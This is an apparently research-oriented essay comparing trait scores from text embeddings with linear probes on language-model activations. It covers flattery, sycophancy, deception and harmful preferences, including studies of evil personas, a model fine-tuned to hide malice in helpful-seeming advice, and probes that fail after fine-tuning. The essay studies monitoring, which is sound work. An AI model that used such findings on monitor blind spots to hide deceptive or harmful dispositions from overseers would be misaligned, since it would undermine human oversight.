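Arousal and dominance were harder to read than valence. On texts not used in training, the correlation for arousal was 0.65 on Facebook but only 0.36 on EmoBank, where dominance reached 0.35. Disagreement among EmoBank's raters explains little of the gap between these two traits and valence, whose direction did well. The raters' agreement was low for all three traits, at 0.34 for valence, 0.25 for arousal and 0.22 for dominance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But by the Spearman–Brown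 formula, averages over ten such raters have reliabilities of about 0.84, 0.77 and 0.74 respectively, which would allow correlations of up to 0.92, 0.88 and 0.86.

Testing the EmoBank arousal direction on its own training texts instead of new ones raised its correlation from 0.36 to 0.42, but doing the same for valence did not raise the correlation. When a direction is weak, more of its correlation on the training texts comes from fitting noise in them, so separate test texts matter most for the traits that are hardest to read from embeddings.

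### Why neutral texts bend the line

If valence ran along a straight line, the directions from negative to neutral texts, from neutral to positive and from negative to positive would all be the same. In all three corpora, the negative-to-neutral and neutral-to-positive directions were closer to the negative-to-positive direction than to each other. The three group averages therefore form a triangle, and the cloud of Fiction4 sentences is curved.

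To separate the bend from position along the line, the researchers defined n as the vector from the negative average to the neutral average, and v as the unit vector pointing from the negative average towards the positive average. The projection k = n · v is the neutral group's position along the line, measured from the negative average, and the remainder, n − kv, is its sideways displacement from the line.

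Suppose the negative, neutral and positive averages bend away from a straight line, lying at (−0.1, 0), (0, 0.06) and (0.1, 0). The direction from negative to neutral is proportional to (0.1, 0.06), and the direction from neutral to positive is proportional to (0.1, −0.06). Each has a cosine of 0.86 with the full negative-to-positive direction, but their cosine with each other is only 0.47.

The full direction is (1, 0), which ignores the sideways displacement. It gives the three averages scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the bend doesn't affect their order or even spacing. But a middling score is ambiguous. A review that is half delighted and half disgusted could lie near (0, 0), while a flat description lies near (0, 0.06), and both score about 0.

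A direction learned from only one half of the scale is more likely to misplace texts from the other half. In the example, the direction from neutral to positive gives negative, neutral and positive texts average scores of −0.086, −0.031 and 0.086, so the gap between negative and neutral looks less than half as wide as the gap between neutral and positive. If the neutral average were at (0, 0.12) instead, the scores would be −0.064, −0.092 and 0.064, and negative texts would score above neutral ones. This reversal occurs whenever the direction from negative to neutral and the direction from neutral to positive have a negative cosine. A flattery direction learned from plain and flattering replies therefore might not score insulting replies below plain ones.

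The study does not identify what sets neutral texts apart. They may differ in intensity. In EmoBank, arousal was unrelated to valence itself but rose as valence moved further from its average, so very pleasant and very unpleasant sentences should both differ from neutral ones along an arousal direction. Neutral texts may also differ in subject matter, for example by more often describing places and routine actions. Normalising embeddings to length one also forces some bend, because no three points on a sphere lie on a straight line. But if the two ends are 0.2 apart, the arc between them rises only 0.005 above the line.

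### Testing for a curve or a second direction

An overall rank correlation is a weak test of how well a direction orders texts in the middle of the scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of texts are positive by the study's definition, 68 per cent neutral and 16 per cent negative. A score that sorted texts perfectly into these three groups, but ordered them at random within each, would have a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the ratings. So the reported correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 can't show that the directions rank mildly cheerful sentences above mildly gloomy ones. A rank correlation within the neutral group alone would test this, as would a separate AUROC for each pair of neighbouring grades.

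The best remedy depends on what the tests find:

- If average scores rise with every grade but in uneven steps, the line is adequate. An increasing curve fitted to graded texts can convert scores to ratings without changing their order.
- If texts with the same score but different sideways positions have different ratings, a second dimension is needed. The investigator can predict ratings from the score alone and then from both coordinates, and keep the second coordinate if it improves predictions for new texts.
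- If ratings are high at both ends and low in the middle, as arousal is along the valence line, the squared distance from the middle will predict them better than the score itself. Another direction in the space may do better still.
- If the two poles can occur together, each needs its own direction. A letter can be both affectionate and hostile, and one line from hostile to affectionate would put it in the middle. Comparing affectionate letters with plain ones, and hostile letters with plain ones, gives two scores. If those scores turn out to be almost exact opposites in new letters, one direction is enough.

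Small samples can create a false bend. One half-scale direction ends at the neutral average and the other starts there, so any error in that average enters the two directions with opposite signs. In the running example, with a noise variance of 0.3 per text and 15 texts in each group, the error in the neutral average has an expected squared length of 0.3/15 = 0.02. Suppose the three true averages lie on a straight line, spaced 0.1 apart. The expected dot product of the two estimated directions is then 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.02 = −0.01. Each direction has a squared length of about 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05, so their cosine is about −0.2, although the true value is 1.

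Using different neutral texts for each direction removes this bias, though noise still pulls the cosine towards zero. The three sentiment corpora probably each contain about two thousand neutral texts or more, so noise in the neutral average should explain little of their bend.

A non-linear classifier is a broader check because it can fit a curve of any shape. If it does no better than a linear one, as happened with the failed topic-sensitivity axis, the problem is probably in the training texts or the embedding.

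### Directions that change with the persona

Research on activations gives another reason to doubt that a direction will hold in a new setting. Trait vectors usually come from a model in its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts them again after prompting the model to adopt other personas, and finds that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona. These differences correspond to differences in how the model behaves under steering and how well probes work. A probe learned from the default assistant may therefore lose accuracy when the model drifts from that role, which is when monitoring is most useful.

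The original direction can still be useful when a persona changes a trait's direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a preference direction learned from the default assistant still steered the model's choices under six personas. Suppose a persona turns a trait's direction so that its cosine with the original is 0.7. Steering by one unit along the original direction still moves the activations 0.7 units along the new one. If texts with and without the trait are two standard deviations apart along the new direction and vary equally in all directions, a probe using the original direction has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.92 for one using the new direction.

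### Probes in persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used differences between personas to build probes that transfer better. Following the method Lu and colleagues used for the Assistant Axis, they had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions as the default assistant, eight deceptive personas (such as a spin doctor) and seven honest ones (such as a fact checker). Each persona had two versions of its instructions. They averaged each persona's layer 14 activations over all its replies, subtracted the mean over personas, and took the principal components of the results.

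The sycophancy experiment used five sycophantic personas, five critical ones and the default assistant, with twelve questions. In both cases the first component cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones, although the calculation did not use those labels.

Mahadik and Skapars then took ten labelled datasets, five for each behaviour, with 84 to 599 training examples and 22 to 201 test examples. They reduced each activation to its scores on the first three components and trained a logistic regression on those scores. These probes usually had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the full activations when the training and test examples came from different datasets, but some did worse when both came from the same dataset.

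Full-activation probes may be fitting quirks of their training data, which would explain this pattern. A probe limited to three coordinates can fit fewer of these quirks, but it also loses features that are useful within a single dataset.

Individual comparisons are uncertain, especially for sycophancy, where no test set has more than 40 examples. With 40 examples, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08. The overall pattern across datasets is better evidence, and it broadly held in tests with an 8-billion-parameter model.

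The five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and the persona coordinates improved transfer between them. One explanation is that researchers use "sycophancy" for more than one behaviour. Three of the datasets concern emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. These need not occur with other forms of sycophancy, such as agreeing that a wrong answer is right. Mahadik and Skapars also consider that the clusters may be an artefact of how they built the persona axis. A researcher with a single sycophancy direction should at least test it separately on several kinds of sycophancy.

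They also combined the deceptive and sycophantic personas into one set of coordinates, which helped many probes trained on one behaviour to detect the other. This is useful for detecting harmful behaviour in general, but it would be a poor way to measure sycophancy because the shared coordinates make it harder to distinguish from deception.

### What carries over to embedders

Literal persona dependence does not affect an embedder, because an embedder does not adopt a persona and gives a text the same vector whoever wrote it. The closest equivalent is dependence on the embedder's instruction. Changing the instruction can change the vector for the same text, so each instruction needs its own trait direction.

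However, a salesman, a courtier and a nervous student flatter in different words, so a direction learned from one of them may miss flattery by the others. Contrastive texts should therefore come from many voices, with some voices held back for testing. Holding back random texts would not reveal the problem, because every voice in the test set would also be in the training set.

The coordinate method could be applied to embeddings almost unchanged. An investigator would have a dozen or more personas answer the same questions, average the embeddings of each persona's replies, and learn a probe from the leading components. Because the questions are shared, subtracting the mean removes much of the subject matter. No published test shows whether the gains seen in activations would also appear in an embedder, where characteristic vocabulary could dominate the components.

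### One flattering sentence in a long report

Averaging over a long document can weaken the relation between a trait and its score, even if the direction is perfect. Suppose one sentence in a twenty-sentence document shifts the trait coordinate by 0.6 and the others don't change it. The average shifts by only 0.6/20 = 0.03. If sentence scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√20 ≈ 0.045, which is larger than the shift.

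Keeping the highest sentence score works much better here than taking the mean, but the mean is better for a trait spread thinly over the whole text. The table gives the AUROC for telling documents with the trait from those without it, under the same assumptions.

| Where the trait appears | Mean of 20 sentences | Maximum of 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, shifted by 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
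| Every sentence, shifted by 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Luongo and colleagues' results fit the second row because answers about a person's mood express that mood throughout, and averaging over sentences tracked depression slightly better than taking the most extreme sentence.

The maximum has its own bias, because a longer document has more chances to produce a high score by accident. With no trait present, the expected maximum in this example is 0.37 above the average for a document of 20 sentences and 0.55 above it for one of 200. Investigators should compare documents of similar length or use the share of passages above a threshold, which does not grow with length in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear probe on language-model activations, averaged over tokens, missed 99 per cent of cyber-attack requests in very long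 prompts. Probes based on a maximum missed less than 8 per cent, though one of them also flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts.

### How to divide a document

Very long texts have to be split because embedders cut off any input beyond their maximum length (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). A compliment after that point has no effect on the vector.

The size of the passages also matters. In *Lost in a Single Vector*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same dilution in document search, where a query's embedding takes the place of the trait direction. They compared embedding a whole document at once with embedding its passages separately and averaging the vectors. With their best embedder, splitting documents into passages of 1,024 tokens raised the average score on a long-document benchmark from 63.4 to 81.9. In a test where one relevant fact is hidden in a text of more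 than 4,000 tokens, the share of searches that ranked the right document first rose from 23 to 74 per cent.

Averaging passage vectors should dilute a short remark as much as the arithmetic above suggests, so the improvement implies that embedding a long document whole weakens such remarks even more. Passages of 128 tokens averaged 61.2, slightly worse than leaving documents undivided, probably because they lacked context. These results are for search, and the best passage size for a trait score may differ, but they are a reason to compare several sizes before settling on single sentences.

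Lyu and colleagues also tried taking the largest value of each entry across the passage vectors. The resulting vector may resemble none of the passages, and using it lowered the result on one question-answering task from 65.0 to 26.7. The maximum recommended for trait scores is instead the highest of the individual passage scores. Computing it requires storing the passage vectors, because their average gives only the mean score.

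Normalising the averaged vector introduces another distortion. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* proves that the average of k unit vectors has length

|μ| = √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) C)

where C is the average of one minus the cosine over all pairs. The more varied the passages, the shorter their average, and scaling it back to length one enlarges its trait score. Take two documents of twenty passages, each with a mean trait score of 0.10. If C is 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, their average vectors have lengths of 0.90 and 0.72, and their scores after normalisation are 0.11 and 0.14. The more varied document now appears to show more of the trait. Averaging the passages' scores directly avoids this.

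The formula applies exactly only to averages of separately embedded passages, but its main prediction also held for texts embedded whole. The paper tested this by joining ten sentences at a time into one text and embedding it with bge-large. The more the sentences differed from one another, the further the text's vector tended to be from theirs (rank correlation 0.88).

### When the embedder changes

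An old trait direction can become useless with a new version of an embedder, even if the similarity between every pair of documents stays the same. Rotating the whole space changes no cosine or dot product, so contrastive training does not determine the space's orientation. Suppose the trait direction is (1, 0) and a text at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8. If the new version rotates the space by 90 degrees counterclockwise, the text moves to (−0.6, 0.8) and scores −0.6 on the old direction. The correct direction is now (0, 1), which gives the text its original score of 0.8.

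Real versions of an embedding model differ by more than a rotation, and their vectors may have different numbers of entries. Engineers who run search systems face the same problem, because they can't compare a query embedded by the new model with documents embedded by the old one. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a learned map from the new space to the old. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), this map keeps 95 to 99 per cent of the recall that re-embedding the whole collection would give.

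A simpler map uses only rotations and reflections. If the rows of matrices X and Y are embeddings of the same texts from the old and new models, orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises the total squared difference between XQ and Y. A trait direction v in the old space then becomes Qᵀv in the new one. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) fitted such maps between seven text embedders, using 10,000 documents for each. These maps gave better search results than unrestricted linear maps. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that the method needs paired examples, vectors with the same number of dimensions and a linear relation between the two spaces.

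A map can give good search results without preserving a trait. In the running example, when half the texts show the trait, its shift of 0.2 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the total variance. A map that reproduced 95 per cent of the variance could lose the trait entirely and still match documents by subject almost perfectly.

Learning the direction again is safer and usually takes less computation. With 135 contrastive pairs, it means embedding 270 texts, compared with the 10,000 documents used to fit each of those maps. The investigator should therefore keep the training texts as well as the direction. A map is worth considering mainly when those texts are lost, or when the old embeddings are still available but their source documents are not.

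Re-embedding the archive is the larger job. Until it is finished, the investigator must score each embedding with the direction for its embedder version, and the two sets of scores have different zero points and units. By scoring one reference collection with both versions, the investigator can convert each set to z-scores and check that the two versions rank the same texts similarly. Without this overlap, a chart of a company's average warmth by month could jump when the embedder changes, even if the company's letters stay the same.

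A provider might also update a hosted embedder without changing its name. An investigator can detect this by storing the embeddings of a few dozen fixed texts and regularly re-embedding them. If the cosine between a text's old and new vectors falls noticeably below 1, the investigator needs to learn the direction again.

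## Does the score describe the text or its writer?

An embedder computes its vector from the text alone, so two identical texts get the same trait score whoever wrote them. Suppose a colleague writes "This is the clearest report you've ever written" in January and again in June. She means it in January, but by June she finds the report muddled and wants a favour. Both messages get the same score on a flattery direction, although only the June message is flattery. A better direction or a larger embedder would still score them the same, because the inputs are identical.

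The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes the point general: no calculation on a piece of data can increase the information that the data carry about something else. If W is the writer's state of mind, T the text and S the score, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The score can carry no more information about the writer than the text does.

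The text can still be evidence about its writer. Suppose half of all reviewers are flatterers, who write effusive replies 60 per cent of the time, and the other half are frank and do so 20 per cent of the time. An effusive reply then comes from a flatterer with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the two groups' replies differ only in how often they are effusive, a reply flagged by its trait score comes from a flatterer with probability at most 0.75. A threshold that flags every effusive reply and half of the others lowers this probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

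### What a language model's activations add

A language model computes its activations from its weights and all the text it has received or written so far. Anyone with the weights and the full transcript can recompute those activations, apart from rounding errors. So if a model writes the same compliment after identical text on two occasions, its activations are the same both times, and no probe could classify one copy as sincere and the other as insincere.

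Activations can differ between identical replies when the context differs. Suppose a chatbot writes the same compliment twice, once when instructed to be frank and once when instructed to please the user. Attention carries information from the instruction into the reply's activations, so a probe may separate the two cases. An embedding of the reply alone is the same in both cases, but an embedding of the instruction and reply together might separate them. Activations can also differ when the whole transcript is the same but the model's weights differ, as they do after fine-tuning.

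An investigator who has only the finished replies misses whatever the prompt would have revealed. If the whole conversation is available, the investigator can give all of it to an embedder, and the practical question is then which information each network keeps.

### Predicting which tasks a model prefers

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* compares the two kinds of vector on the same conversations. It investigates whether a language model's activations represent how much the model favours a task (an evaluative representation) or only what the task is about (a descriptive one). For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

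They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and let the model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. From the choices, they estimated a utility μ for each task, such that

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. A task whose utility is 1 higher than another's wins about 84 per cent of the time.

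The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of the task prompt. The prompt contained only that task, so the probe could not compare two options. On new tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87, so the probes captured more than the models' liking for maths and dislike of harmful requests.

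The text baseline was a linear probe trained on embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B to predict the same utilities. The activation probes outperformed it for both models, by a larger margin on topics left out of training.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, gives a sense of how large the lead was. On left-out topics, a probe on Gemma's activations had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a probe on the pre-trained version, before chat training, and 0.35 for a probe on embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has only 22 million parameters. After a reader objected that such a small embedder was an unfair baseline, the researcher tried Qwen3 embeddings and reported that they did almost as well as the pre-trained model.

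Much of the apparent advantage of activations over text in the earlier comparison thus came from using a weak embedder. The remaining gap roughly equals the difference between Gemma before and after chat training. Chat training may give a model preferences of its own, but it may also teach the model to collect information about a request at the end of the user's turn, where the researchers read the chat model's activations. The second effect would make a probe more accurate even if the model had no evaluative representation.

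### The evil persona

A stronger test changes what the model favours while keeping the tasks the same. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They then added a reply that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of the reply. They did this once with no persona and once after a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. They also gave the embedder the same conversations.

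The table gives the average score of the harmful version minus that of its benign partner. Each score has an arbitrary zero point, which cancels in the subtraction, so the sign of the difference is meaningful.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B embeddings | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

With no persona, both probes scored harmful requests lower. Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations scored them higher, while the probe on the embeddings still scored them lower, though the gap shrank by more than two thirds. As a control, the researchers used Aura, a persona that claims to have subjective experience but has no preference for harm. Aura narrowed the gap in Gemma's activations without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the reversal.

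A simple calculation explains why the reversal is hard for an embedding. Suppose an embedding were just the sum of a vector p for the persona prompt and a vector t for the rest of the conversation. The difference between the two scores would then be

v · (p + t_harmful) − v · (p + t_benign) = v · (t_harmful − t_benign)

The persona cancels out, so it could not change the gap. To reverse the gap, the network must combine the prompt with the request, so that the same request moves one way along v under one persona and the opposite way under another. An embedding could preserve both the persona and the request perfectly and still fail this test.

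Embedders can make such combinations in some cases. The researchers also scored true and false statements that both models had classified correctly in all three attempts. By default, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones on Gemma's probe, but after a prompt describing a compulsive liar, they scored 1.84 lower. The embedder's score also changed sign under an instruction to lie, so the text of an instruction can be enough for an embedder to reverse a score. The evil persona's prompt is also explicit about what the character likes, so it is unclear why the embedder reversed its score for the instruction to lie but not for the evil persona.

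The two networks differ less than the table suggests. The researchers tested harmful requests in both language models, at the end of the user's turn and at the end of the reply. The evil persona clearly reversed the gap between harmful and benign requests only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In the other three cases it shrank the gap without reversing it, much as it did for the embedder. At the end of the user's turn, the embedder separated harmful from benign requests better than the activation probes did.

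The researchers also trained both probes on the default assistant's choices. A probe trained on embeddings of tasks under several personas might learn to reverse its score, if the embeddings contain the right combinations. Training on more personas helped the activation probes. With 2,000 training tasks in total, their average correlation on personas left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. A comparable test on embeddings would show whether the embedder discards the information or whether the baseline probe's training didn't require it.

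### Readings that follow the instruction

A probe whose score changes with the persona prompt might be detecting the instruction rather than the model's own preference. The researchers give several reasons to doubt this. In one test, they told the model that it loved maths but hated cheese, then offered it a maths problem about cheese without telling it how to weigh the two. Across 48 prompts of this kind, changes in the probe's score still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. Steering also moved Gemma's choices towards whichever task the researchers picked, even when the persona would have rejected it, but had no comparable effect in Qwen.

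In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to make the character love or hate a particular subject. Among 50 tasks, the probe score changed most for the one on that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. They argue that a purely descriptive probe would miss such a small edit. But an embedder also receives the edited sentence, and the lying instruction shows that an embedder can sometimes apply one part of a text to another. The biography test therefore supports the claim that activations track preferences, but it doesn't show that embeddings can't track them too.

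### When only the weights differ

Activations have their clearest advantage when the text stays the same and the model changes. The researchers took eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned to have a different character, such as sarcastic, loving or remorseful. One had learned to hide malice in advice that seems helpful. They measured each version's preferences over the same tasks with no persona prompt, so an embedder would give each task the same vector for all eleven.

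A probe trained on the original Llama's activations predicted each version's preferences better than the original model's preferences did. The malicious version's preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the original's and 0.25 with the probe's predictions. The probe therefore picked up something about the new character that was not in the text. But a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6 per cent of the variance, and the researchers picked the best of five layers for each version, which favours the probe.

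Someone could train a separate probe on embeddings for each version, using that version's choices as labels. The probe might predict the choices well, but its information about the character would come from the labels, so it could not detect a change in a model until someone collected new choices.

An activation probe can also miss a change in the weights. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic and read its activations under a matching persona prompt. The default assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadistic model's preferences, while a new probe trained on that model's activations reached 0.71. The activations still encoded the preferences, but not along the old probe's direction. An investigator monitoring a model therefore needs to recheck the probe against the model's behaviour after each round of fine-tuning.

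### Queries with misleading wording

Language models and embedders may also keep different information about a text when no persona or hidden motive is involved. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what a user's request requires of an AI system, labelling each request on three yes-or-no questions: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does.

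They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using activations at the last prompt token in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained similar classifiers on word counts, short sequences of words and characters, and embeddings from E5-large-v2. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each method got all three answers right. Random guessing would score 12.5 per cent.

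| Method | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes (range over four models) | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| E5 embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |

Each misleading request contained wording that pointed to a wrong answer on one of the questions. For example, one request states how many cables are listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests that someone needs to search a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The probes lost about a third of their accuracy on these requests, and the embeddings lost more than half. The embeddings did slightly better than word counts on the ordinary requests and slightly worse on the misleading ones, so any information they contain about meaning beyond what word counts capture gave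 a linear classifier little help with these questions.

The comparison favours the activation probes in two ways. Choo and colleagues chose the best layer for each question (layers 14, 7 and 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B), while only the final output was available from the embedder. E5-large-v2 is also much smaller than any of the four models. An embedder built from an 8-billion-parameter language model might do considerably better here, since a larger embedder closed most of the gap to the pre-trained model in the preference experiments. The misleading requests are a useful stress test but not a sample of what people write, because language models wrote and checked them.

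The same experiments also compare a model's activations with what it writes. When Choo and colleagues asked Llama to classify the ordinary requests in words, it got all three answers right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the probe. In 29.6 per cent of cases, the probe was fully right and the written answer was not. An embedder that scored only the written answers would miss the information the probe found in the activations. But part of the gap may arise because the probe learned from 1,600 labelled examples, while Llama was given four. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

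### Which claims each score can support

| Claim | Score from a text embedding | Score from a language model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| This text has a warm tone | Yes, if the scores agree with human ratings of similar texts | Yes, on the same condition, with one unchanged model reading every text |
| This collection contains more flattery than that one | Yes, if subject matter and length do not explain the difference | Yes, on the same condition, usually with more computation |
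| This model is now favouring harmful requests | Only as far as the conversation shows it | Yes, for the model that supplied the activations, if the probe works under the current persona |
| This writer is a flatterer | Not from one text | Not from one reading |

A claim about a text's tone needs no assumption about the writer's motive. The colleague's June message is as warm as her January message, so the two should get similar warmth scores. Labelling the same score "sincerity" would be misleading, because no rating of the text could confirm that it measures sincerity. Flattery is a mixed case, because the word can mean effusive praise or praise that the speaker doesn't believe, and only the effusiveness is in the text.

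A claim about a collection of texts also requires knowing who wrote them. If a chatbot's average warmth score rises from one month to the next, its replies have become warmer, but the chatbot itself may not have changed. More users may have written to it about bereavement, which it usually responds to gently. Sending the same questions to the old and new versions of the chatbot would distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users.

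An activation reading describes the model's state in one context. On Gemma, adding the preference vector made the evil persona's open-ended replies more evil but did not measurably change how evil the default assistant's replies were. The direction seems to represent what the current persona favours. A high reading on a harmful request is a reason to examine that conversation, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave with another persona.

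Some dispositions may not appear in ordinary text at all. Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits into those that a model expresses without steering, latent traits that steering can amplify, and those that resist steering. Scoring a model's everyday replies would find the traits it already expresses, but it would give a latent trait a low score no matter how many replies the investigator collected. Steering can expose a latent trait, but it doesn't show whether any realistic prompt would bring the trait out.

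### What repeated samples add

In the reviewer example, an effusive reply is three times as likely from a flatterer as from a frank person. If replies are independent, each effusive one triples the odds that the writer is a flatterer, so four in a row raise even odds to 81 to 1. If all four follow the same customer-service script, they are not independent and provide little more evidence than one.

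The benefit of more texts therefore depends on how varied their situations are. Suppose the variance of a trait score has three sources: lasting differences between writers (σ_w²), each writer's own reaction to a particular situation (σ_s²), and everything else that varies from text to text (σ_e²). If an investigator averages n texts by each writer, spread evenly over m situations, the share of the variance that reflects lasting differences is

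σ_w² / (σ_w² + σ_s²/m + σ_e²/n)

If the variance in scores is 0.2 between writers, 0.3 between situations and 0.5 between texts from the same situation, then the writer accounts for a 0.20 share of the variance in the score of a single text. Averaging twenty texts from one situation raises that share to 0.38, and no number of texts from that situation can raise it above 0.40. Averaging twenty texts from twenty different situations raises it to 0.83. A hundred emails to the same manager can therefore give less information about a person than twenty messages to different people.

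An investigator can easily test a language model in varied situations by starting new conversations and changing the topic, the user's apparent status or the system prompt. Rare behaviour can still be missed. If a trait appears in 1 per cent of situations, the probability that it appears in none of 100 randomly chosen situations is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so it is better to include situations that are likely to provoke it. Activation readings need the same variety, because each one also comes from a single context.

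If the colleague uses the same words for sincere and insincere praise, more samples of the same kind will never separate the two. The investigator needs situations in which a sincere writer and a flatterer would write different things. For example, the investigator could ask a chatbot to comment on 20 good essays and 20 poor ones, as judged by independent graders. Suppose a frank chatbot's replies have an average warmth score of 0.30 for good essays and −0.05 for poor ones, while a flatterer's averages are 0.30 and 0.28. If the standard deviation is 0.2 per reply, the gap between each chatbot's good-essay and poor-essay averages has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.06, which is small enough to tell a gap of 0.35 from one of 0.02. An embedder is enough for this test because the evidence of flattery comes from how the scores change with essay quality.
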